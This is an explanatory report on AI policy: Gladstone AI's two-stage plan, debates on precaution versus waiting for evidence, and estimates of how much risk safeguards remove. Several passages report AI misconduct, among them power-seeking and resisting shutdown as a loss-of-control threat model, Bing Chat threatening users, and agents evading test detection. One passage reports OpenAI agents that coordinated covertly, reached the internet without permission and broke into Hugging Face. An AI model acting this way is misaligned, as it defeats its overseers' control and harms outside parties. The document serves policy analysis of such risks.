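# Reducing catastrophic AI risk within one to three years while building lasting safeguards

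## The two-stage strategy and where it came from

The two-stage strategy is a proposal for how governments should reduce catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. In the first stage, which lasts one to three years, a government uses its existing powers and voluntary agreements with companies to make an AI disaster less likely. It might test the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities, set temporary safety rules for the companies that build them, and restrict the sale of the chips they run on. In the second stage, the government replaces these stopgaps with statutes, a specialised agency and agreements with other countries. Those take years to prepare, so officials start on them at the beginning of the first stage.

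The strategy in this form comes from *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan that Gladstone AI, a small American company, wrote for the US State Department. *Defense in Depth* proposed steps by which the executive branch could "buy down catastrophic AI risk in the near term (1-3 years)" while preparing long-term safeguards. Buying down a risk means spending money or effort, or accepting delay, now so that a catastrophe becomes less likely or less severe over a stated period. Harris, Harris and Beall argued against simply waiting for Congress because, in their view, AI was advancing so fast that events could overtake an ordinary policy before it took effect.

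An *interim safeguard* is a measure that can take effect within months, under existing law or by voluntary agreement, and that its makers expect to replace. One example is an export rule that a department can issue on its own authority. A *durable framework* is a law, agency or treaty that its makers intend to outlast both the current government and the technology that prompted it. An act of Congress that creates a licensing agency would be part of such a framework. An export rule can be issued quickly, but a new president can drop it just as quickly. A statute is slow to pass and slow to correct if Congress gets it wrong.

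### The risks and the basic vocabulary

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Gladstone's definition is looser. Harris and colleagues put human extinction at the upper end but set no lower limit, so two people who accept the definition may give probabilities for very different events.

Such harm could come from misuse, which Gladstone calls weaponization. A person, group or state might deliberately use AI to attack others, for instance by designing a pathogen or disabling a power grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that all four chatbots produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. Such help falls well short of the ability to cause mass death, but it means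 that the companies' safeguards against misuse do not always work.

Catastrophe could also come about through loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* reports Gladstone's reasoning that a very capable system finds effective ways to reach its goal, and that for most goals these include gaining power. The simplest example is staying switched on, since a system that is off cannot achieve anything. Such a system can be dangerous even if no one steals or abuses it, so rules about who may use a model do not by themselves deal with the problem.

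The evidence for loss of control is less direct. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of scientists, which judged that the systems of the time could not cause it. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

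A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when Gladstone finished its plan, but newer models have since far surpassed it.

A model's *weights*, the numbers it acquires in training, are in effect the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot take them back. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, adds that users can retrain such a model to get round its built-in safeguards. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), a companion study for the State Department, estimated that adapting a model for use as a weapon costs only hundreds of dollars. It also found that some open models trailed the best proprietary ones by less than a year.

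*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Legislators often use it as a rough sign of capability, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable and developers can estimate the figure before training starts. Harris and colleagues reported in their survey that the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year. The measure becomes less reliable as researchers find better training methods, because the same ability then takes less compute. Gladstone conceded that this could eventually make compute-based controls impractical.

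The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the body within the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that CAISI is the renamed AI Safety Institute.

### How a nonproliferation office came to commission it

Edouard and Jeremie Harris, two brothers who had run an AI start-up, became alarmed after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, because it seemed to them to show that developers could keep making AI systems more capable just by making them larger. They began briefing American officials in 2021. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the first press account of the plan, reports that officials agreed the risks were serious but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security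 and Nonproliferation, whose staff already dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the bureau invited bids for a report that would help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, then a company of four, won the $250,000 contract. The Harrises and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, spent thirteen months on the plan and consulted more than 200 people in governments, AI companies, cloud providers and research groups. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that they also brought weapons specialists from across the government into workshops to challenge the draft recommendations. Gladstone delivered the plan on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later.

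This history helps explain why so much of the plan resembles arms control, with its licences, export restrictions, supply chains and proposed international inspectorate. The document carries little official weight. Its first page states that the views are the authors' own. Egan reported for CNN, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, that a State Department official confirmed that the department had commissioned the report but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. When TIME asked what the bureau had decided about adding AI to its list, the department did not reply.

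### Five lines of effort

The plan groups its recommendations into five "lines of effort", a term from military planning for a set of tasks that serve one purpose.

| Line of effort | Main measures | Who acts, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interim safeguards | A monitoring centre, temporary safety rules, a task force, supply-chain controls | Executive branch, years 1 to 3 |
| 2. Preparedness | Training for officials, agreed warning signs, contingency plans | Federal agencies, in the time that line 1 gains |
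| 3. Safety research and standards | Public funding for research on making AI safe and controllable; technical standards | Federal agencies, in the time that line 1 gains |
| 4. Agency and liability law | A regulator with licensing powers, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers | Congress, for year 4 onward |
| 5. International law and supply chain | A treaty, an international agency to verify compliance, joint controls with allies | Diplomacy in the near term, institutions later |

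Chip controls and temporary rules come first because they slow the spread of dangerous systems, and the rest of the plan depends on that delay. Officials use the time to learn the subject, agree on what would count as a warning, and write contingency plans for particular scenarios. From those plans, they learn how much notice the government needs before another actor could build a system of a given power. The later regulator then sets limits that preserve that much notice; the plan's worked example aims for 18 months. Meanwhile, researchers develop the technical standards that the regulator will enforce. Once the domestic rules exist, the United States can make a concrete proposal to other countries.

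Edouard Harris gave VentureBeat a shorter version, saying that the government should stabilise the situation, strengthen its abilities in safety and security, and put in place the laws and agreements under which developers can build more powerful systems "once the first two conditions are met". On this account, the second stage would also let development continue.

Harris and colleagues describe a single set of safeguards for responsible development, which the executive branch would establish, Congress would formalise and a treaty would extend abroad. They want to start with existing authorities, which are quick to use, and add legislation later because those authorities have gaps. Congress cannot wait until the fourth year to begin work, however. In June 2024, three months after the plan came out, Gladstone AI (2024) issued a guide urging members of Congress to take up licensing, liability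 and whistleblower protection.

The strategy fails if the first line gains no time, either because the executive branch acts late or because the measures do not slow anything. The agencies and treaties would then be in place only after the danger they were meant to address.

### The four interim actions, and what exists in December 2026

The first line of effort has four actions. By December 2026, the American government had a close counterpart to one of them, the task force, and partial or voluntary counterparts to the others. This comparison covers only their functions.

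Gladstone wanted an **AI observatory**, a government centre to monitor advanced AI and keep officials accurately informed about the field. CAISI does part of this work, but testing individual models is a narrower job than monitoring the whole industry. According to *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, a response from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the administration's July 2025 plan emphasised national security evaluations of frontier models, led by CAISI, and called for agencies to plan for AI incidents and share information about vulnerabilities.

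**Mandatory interim safeguards.** The nearest counterpart to the mandate Gladstone wanted is a voluntary accord of 29 September between the White House and AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Under the first deadlines, reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), describes the accord as nonbinding. Gladstone wanted a mandate because competition pushes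 companies to put speed ahead of safety, and a company under that pressure can leave a nonbinding accord when it likes.

Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a White House interagency task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The group formally adopted its charter later that month, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It presses companies to meet deadlines they have accepted voluntarily, whereas Gladstone's task force was to oversee compulsory safeguards.

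**Supply-chain controls.** When Gladstone wrote, the United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips. Gladstone wanted tighter controls that would also cover cloud services and the models themselves. The July 2025 plan proposed stronger export controls, according to MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. Researchers at IAPS noted that the administration had committed only to exploring location verification, a way to catch smuggling by checking where a chip is.

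The dates are not encouraging for a strategy that depends on a head start. The first stage lasts three years and ends in February 2027, counting from delivery of the plan. The White House announced its task force two years and seven months into that period.

### How people received the plan

Press coverage in March 2024 focused mostly on one proposal from the later stage. Gladstone recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of compute. The new agency would set the limit, and the plan mentions a level just above GPT-4 only as an example. TIME sent a summary of this recommendation to Greg Allen, who directed the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen thought it "extremely unlikely" that the government would adopt it. American policy at the time used compute thresholds to decide which developers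 had to report more and face closer oversight, but it did not make training above any threshold a crime. Allen expected that to change only after an outside shock.

The forecast has held so far. The Biden White House responded to the plan by pointing to its own executive order on AI, and the Trump administration moved further from restriction. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, describes the Trump administration's approach as pro-innovation and recalls Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that too much restriction would paralyse a promising technology. The think tank also argued that the government still had a critical part to play in national security.

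Allen also doubted a second proposal, that the authorities should urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. A US ban would not apply abroad, and Allen wondered whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe. Edouard Harris acknowledged to TIME that the recommendation was very hard to make, but defended it on the grounds that a model that looks safe on release may prove dangerous later, when no one can withdraw it.

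Both of Allen's objections concern particular prohibitions, and a government could reject those and keep the two-stage structure. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, took roughly that position. Interviewed for *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (Krietzberg, 2024), he found "a lot of hype" in the document and, judging by the systems of early 2024, doubted that human-level AI was near. He still thought the five lines of effort were a good way forward, and especially approved of the one on supply-chain security, but he expected regulation to be very hard to write. People already worried about AI were more favorable. *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised the plan as detailed and concrete, though the writer had read only the executive summary and skimmed the rest.

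The more damaging criticism was about evidence. Gladstone had asked people at leading AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and reported answers from 4 to 20 percent. The figures were widely repeated, but Krietzberg reported that one of the Harrises later said they came from five to ten people, and the plan itself described them as informal and probably biased. The absence of such an incident in 2024 does not show whether the estimates were sound, since even the highest implied an 80 percent chance that none would happen. On loss of control, Gladstone admitted that it had no direct evidence that a future human-level system would behave either dangerously or safely, and relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. Krietzberg countered with a remark about extinction risk in general that Suresh Venkatasubramanian,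 a computer scientist and former White House adviser, had made the year before: "There's no science in X risk." Venkatasubramanian wanted governments to deal first with the harms that AI was already doing.

Harris and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argued that a plan should leave a wide margin of safety because the worst outcomes are extreme and irreversible. They acknowledged that this approach risked excessive regulation, which could hurt innovation and American competitiveness, and that some of their recommendations might be flawed.

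## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is complete

A government with incomplete evidence of a catastrophic risk can regulate now, wait until it knows more, or prepare to regulate quickly if rules prove necessary. Preparing means hiring experts, collecting information and settling legal powers. The two-stage strategy combines temporary rules now with preparation for later ones. Whether the temporary rules are worth their drawbacks depends on how much preparation could achieve without them.

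### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, companies have invested in the technology and other products depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models are an extreme case, since people learn what users do with a model only after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

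The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a closely related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Rules can also become entrenched. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. It also cites SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have required a new bill. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a leading model from a base whose final training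 run apparently cost less than $6 million.

### Precaution

The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection against a serious harm. The strictest form, as Winter and Bullock describe it, forbids any activity that might endanger the public until someone proves the activity safe. For AI, that could mean a ban on research or a licensing system like the one for new drugs. The European Union uses a milder form, in which officials weigh the disadvantages of regulating against those of failing to regulate.

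The case for precaution is that human extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can repeal a bad rule, if slowly. If the worst outcome is bad enough, even a small chance of it outweighs a large chance of an ordinary benefit. Harris and colleagues used this argument to ask for a wide margin of safety.

Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it tells a government what to do about AI. Restrictions in democracies might not lower the total risk, because authoritarian states would continue the research. Advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Excessive caution can also cause deaths. In their view, heavy regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution from the plants that ran instead.

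The argument about benefits is weaker against a rule that lasts a year or two, because such a rule only delays the benefits, though people who would have been cured in those years still lose out. The argument about foreign research is harder to answer. If rivals are only months behind, a long domestic restriction mostly changes who builds the dangerous system first. The case for precaution is therefore strongest for short measures against irreversible harms.

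### Waiting for evidence

Others want the government to wait until it can show what it is protecting the public from. California Governor Gavin Newsom said in his veto of SB 1047 that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued for keeping the existing rules until researchers understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

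*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, states the position more carefully. It calls for strong evidence of risk before a government adopts a policy that requires a major commitment. This is sensible, because a burdensome restriction based on a wrong account of the danger protects nobody, and restricting a chatbot achieves little if attackers can get the same help from a search engine.

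The main reply, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), is that a government that waits for evidence may never get it. Companies hold much of it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory or have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers disregarded safety warnings partly because of that record.

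Casper and colleagues also see the demand for proof as a familiar tactic. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and fossil fuel interests later used similar language about climate change. Bommasani's article had seventeen authors, and five of them, including a vice-president at Meta, had company ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong, and some people who ask for evidence about AI have nothing to gain from delay.

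The more useful part of the reply distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. A requirement to register any model above a certain training compute will sometimes cover a harmless model, but its developer would only have to do some paperwork, whereas a ban that made the same mistake would keep a useful product off the market.

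"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute, and had partial proposals for two more.

Bommasani's article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though according to Casper and colleagues it gave regulators no particular role in them. The two groups still disagree about compulsion. The case for it is that companies have a reason not to record what they know about dangers. Lawyers commonly advise them to avoid writing such things down, because an opposing lawyer may one day read them to a jury.

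Forcing companies to report does not guarantee good evidence, though. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a white paper on regulation and complex systems, warns that companies learn to satisfy formal categories while the harm moves somewhere less visible. A government that collects reports therefore also needs people who can tell when a report meets the requirements but misses the harm.

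### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI start from the fact that finding such people takes time. Under their strategy, which they call *radical optionality*, the government would avoid heavy regulation for now while building its ability to regulate competently later.

The argument has four premises. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. The institutions for that oversight take years to build. If all four hold, a government that waits for clear evidence will only start hiring when it should already be regulating, but detailed rules written today will probably be wrong.

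The word "radical" refers to the effort. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation, even on measures with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, because success in the other 5 percent of cases would repay the money many times over. The money would go to expert staff, model testing, secure channels for information and better protection of model weights. They also want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models a law covers, so the definition can keep up with the technology. Hadfield (2026) argues similarly in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that law has to supply both the rules and the machinery that generates them, such as registration systems for frontier models and for autonomous AI agents.

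People who favour precaution can object that preparation alone offers no protection, since a well-staffed agency that has issued no rules will not stop a dangerous release. Winter and Bullock answer that only light measures can pass, so even supporters of a ban should back them in the meantime. The evidence for this political claim is mixed. California and New York have passed transparency laws for frontier developers, but Winter and Bullock themselves say that a Senate bill for federal testing of AI models never had a serious chance of passing.

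Libertarians have the opposite worry, that an agency which acquires the means to regulate will find reasons to use them. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise that no one will abuse the new authorities. He proposes oversight by elected politicians and measures chosen because they are hard to abuse. Winter and Bullock decided not to recommend a large expansion of emergency powers because of the same risk. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they believe the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company over a contract negotiation.

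That decision could leave a government without the legal power to stop a company that refused to cooperate in a sudden crisis, even though the government would have good information and capable staff.

### The normal-technology objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments should plan around an AI catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, with people in control throughout. They call the risk of AI systems catastrophically escaping human control "speculative", meaning that it may turn out not to exist. Similarly, when astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, the true chance was either zero or certainty, and better measurements settled which.

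Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people have powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. The two aims sometimes conflict. Releasing models openly gives defenders better tools and prevents dependence on a few companies, but it would be a disaster if one of those models were uncontrollable. Central control has the reverse effects. They therefore want governments to start with "no regret" policies that help in either case, such as early-warning systems, incident reports and more technical expertise in government. Most of these also appear on the lists of Casper's group or of Winter and Bullock.

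Slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They still oppose strict limits on who can have powerful models, because the best models are at most a few months ahead of the publicly available ones and restriction could delay access only by that long. They would instead direct public effort to defences that work wherever an attack comes from. Against biological attacks, for example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more thoroughly. They admit that this plan requires Congress to legislate and many agencies to cooperate, and that the federal government is bad at both.

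*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a LessWrong post, is one reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It says their policy conclusions may still be correct, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more important.

A recent incident is more troublesome for their argument that a dangerous system would fail tests in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusted it with important work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe what happened when OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its internal AI agents hacking exercises to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company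 that hosts AI models. The harm was nowhere near catastrophic, but it happened during testing, when, according to the argument, developers would catch such behaviour safely.

The value of the few months gained through restriction depends on how people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. On this point they are closer to the two-stage strategy than their criticism of nonproliferation suggests.

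### Comparing the three choices

A small calculation with invented numbers shows which disagreement about facts matters most. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a particular danger appears, and that financial costs, lost innovation and harm are all measured in the same units.

Adopting a rule now brings a loss of 10 whether or not the danger comes, and the rule prevents all the damage. Waiting brings no loss if the danger stays away and a loss of 100 if it comes. Preparing brings a loss of 2 in every case. If the danger comes, the government also adopts the rule, which adds 10, and the damage done before the rule takes effect adds *r*.

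| Choice | Cost if no danger (80%) | Cost if danger (20%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Prepare, with *r* = 15 | 2 | 27 | 7 |
| Prepare, with *r* = 60 | 2 | 72 | 16 |

The average cost of preparing is 2 + 0.2 × (10 + *r*), which equals 10, the cost of regulating now, when *r* is 30. If *r* is below 30, preparing is the cheapest choice. If *r* is above 30, the government should regulate now, although preparing is still better than waiting as long as *r* is below 80.

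Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind because no similar past events exist from which to calculate the probability of an AI disaster, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that nobody should treat the 20 percent as a measurement, but one can repeat the calculation with other probabilities. At 10 percent, the break-even value of *r* rises to 70, and at 40 percent it falls to 10. Preparation can be ruled out regardless of *r* only if the probability is below about 2 percent, where waiting is best, or above 80 percent, where regulating now is best. Between those figures, the best choice depends on *r*, and so on how much warning the government gets and how fast it can use it.

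The assumption that an early rule works fully favors regulating now. If a rule written in ignorance prevented only 80 percent of the damage, regulating now would cost 14 on average, and preparation would be the best option up to an *r* of 50. A rule that prevented half the damage would cost 20, no better than waiting. These figures illustrate Winter and Bullock's complaint about badly aimed laws.

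The public has had some warning of AI risks so far. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical, and Anthropic disclosed this, which showed the public what such models could do. But Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a similar model to everyone without notice would probably have been legal, so the warning depended on the developer's choice.

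Other evidence suggests that future warnings may be short. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI comes to automate most AI research, progress could outrun ordinary policymaking, so governments must prepare in advance. People are also reluctant to believe in exponential growth, which leaves less time to act. Winter and Bullock recall that in early 2020 epidemiologists were still dismissing COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu.

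The value of *r* also differs from one danger to another. Chan and colleagues note that attackers and defenders in computer security can both work at the speed of AI, whereas a virus spreads by itself and people have to make and administer a vaccine. Acting late would therefore probably do more harm in biology. The same government could sensibly impose a rule against one danger now and only prepare for another, a combination that none of the general positions quite recommends.

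### Five tests for measures in the near term

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development, that is, to limit its speed deliberately. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the request in August. It found the evidence on the risks incomplete but thought that some preparation was justified, and it proposed five tests for any measure taken in the near term:

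1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

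The third test in effect favors preparation. A rule that costs 10 and brings no other benefit would fail it even if *r* were 60, although the rule would then be the best choice. The tests are therefore a good guide when a government can expect useful warning, but too strict when it can't. IFP partly allows for this by proposing thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Crossing one would prompt a company to move resources elsewhere.

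A larger budget for CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, passes these tests. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. According to Bullock, its British counterpart receives ten times as much as CAISI does now. The money would pay for examining the most capable models and would not slow anyone's use of existing ones. If automated research proved harmless, the staff could still assess cyber and biological risks. Careful companies would lose nothing. The proposal comes closest to failing the fifth test, because IFP would also place CAISI staff inside the companies and let the agency advise on export controls, and officials could abuse the influence they gain from both roles. However, the proposal does not give CAISI the power to forbid a model.

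A ban on new AI data centres clearly fails the tests. IFP does not score the idea but criticises it as a possible product of public panic. Data centres run hospital software and customer service as well as risky experiments, so a ban would miss the target set by the first test and slow the spread of useful AI. If the danger never came, the country would have given up the computing capacity for nothing. A country that adopted the ban alone would fall behind less cautious ones. The ban has some merit only on the fifth test, because it leaves officials little discretion to misuse, but it would also protect companies that already own data centres from new competitors.

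## Estimating how much risk a measure removes

A measure can pass all five of IFP's tests and still remove almost no risk, so a government also needs to estimate how much risk the measure removes.

Anyone who says that a measure reduces risk should be able to state the period, the mechanism and the cost. "Strengthen oversight of frontier AI" does not meet this standard, because nobody could work out what it would prevent. A rule requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers from 2027 to 2029 could meet it. The rule would work by stopping would-be attackers from buying the genetic material of a dangerous virus. Its cost would include the companies' staff and software, delays to honest researchers, and the inspectors' pay. The rule would lower the probability of an epidemic, whereas a stockpile of protective masks would lower its severity.

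Naming the mechanism also gives officials something to check early. Within months they can count how many companies screen their orders, whereas decades of observation might not show whether the annual chance of an engineered epidemic had fallen from 1 percent to half a percent.

### Years and layers

A risk figure means little without a period. If *h* is the probability of a catastrophe in any one year, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The risk over the whole period is therefore:

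1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

Multiplying a small annual risk by the number of years gives a good enough estimate of the total risk over a short period. For an annual risk of 1 percent, the total over three years is 2.97 percent, close to the estimate of 3 percent. Over a century the total is 63 percent, but multiplication would give 100 percent.

The formula holds only if the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful for a technology that improves this fast. When the annual risks differ, the total risk is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each year. For example, annual risks of 0.5, 1 and 3 percent give a total of 4.45 percent over three years. Halving only the first year's risk removes about a quarter of a percentage point from that total, while halving only the third year's removes about one and a half points. A slow measure can therefore be worth more than a quick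 one if it is ready when the risk is highest.

Most plans rely on several safeguards at once. If the safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply. For example, if two safeguards each let through 10 percent of attacks, only 1 percent get past both.

Officials cannot add up the separate contributions that measures make to reducing the same risk. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak then permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratory research would halve the first probability, and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage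 point. Once one is in place, the other would remove only a quarter of a point, because less risk is left. An official who added the two separate estimates would conclude that the measures remove all the risk, when a quarter of a percentage point would remain.

Shared weaknesses distort an estimate more. A group skilled enough to get round a chatbot's restrictions may also be able to disguise a DNA order. Or the AI developer and the DNA company may work from the same list of dangerous organisms and miss the same new one. If half of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both, the two layers that each let through 10 percent of attacks will together let through about 5.3 percent, more than five times the figure for independent layers. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each still stops 90 percent of attacks.

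### Removing a risk or postponing it

Many interim safeguards work by delay, and the value of a delay depends on the kind of danger. Some dangers add risk every year. If a new capability adds one percentage point to the annual risk of an epidemic for as long as people have it, delaying the capability by a year avoids about one percentage point of risk in total. The annual risk afterwards is as high as it would have been without the delay.

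Other dangers arise only once. Suppose that the first AI system able to escape human control carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe whenever someone builds it. Delaying it from the third year to the fourth lowers the three-year risk by five percentage points but leaves the total risk unchanged. A government that measured only the three-year risk would mistake the delay for a reduction in total risk. The delay lowers total risk only if people use the extra time to make the system safer. If researchers learn in that year how to make it half as dangerous, total risk falls by 2.5 points.

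In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd argues for preparing a slowdown because an extra year would give people time for other work, such as researching how to control AI and improving security at AI companies. Todd thinks the year would help most when AI systems become able to speed up their own development. By the same reasoning, a year of delay may reduce risk very little if it comes too early or if everyone spends it waiting.

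One argument favors going faster instead. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, describes earlier work in which faster technological progress slightly reduces existential risk because it also brings safeguards sooner. If humanity must pass through a dangerous period anyway, a shorter one means fewer years of exposure. The argument is plausible for recurring dangers that new technology can end, as better vaccines might for some pathogens. It is weaker for a danger that comes once, unless safety research speeds up more than the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe.

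### A forecast for AI-enabled epidemics

The most direct estimate of what safeguards might achieve concerns biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated how that probability would change if AI systems reached various levels of ability, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

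The annual risks below are the experts' median answers. The three-year risks come from the formula above, assuming that the forecast for 2028 holds for three years in a row.

| Scenario | Annual risk | Three-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 3.7% |
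| The influenza scenario, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The experts gave the 0.4 percent for the influenza scenario, so the safeguards reduce the three-year risk from 3.7 percent to 1.2, or by two and a half percentage points. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 1.5 percent and then the 0.4 percent without mentioning that scenario, which makes the risk appear to fall from 4.4 percent.

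That reduction depends on adopting several demanding measures together. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and prevent users from bypassing the models' restrictions. The major economies would also have to require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The United States does not require developers to keep weights private, so a government that adopted screening alone should not claim the full two and a half points.

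Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The condition for the 1.5 percent forecast was therefore already met when the study came out. The experts would not necessarily have put the current risk at 1.5 percent, though, because some of them might have decided that the test was a worse guide to danger than they had thought.

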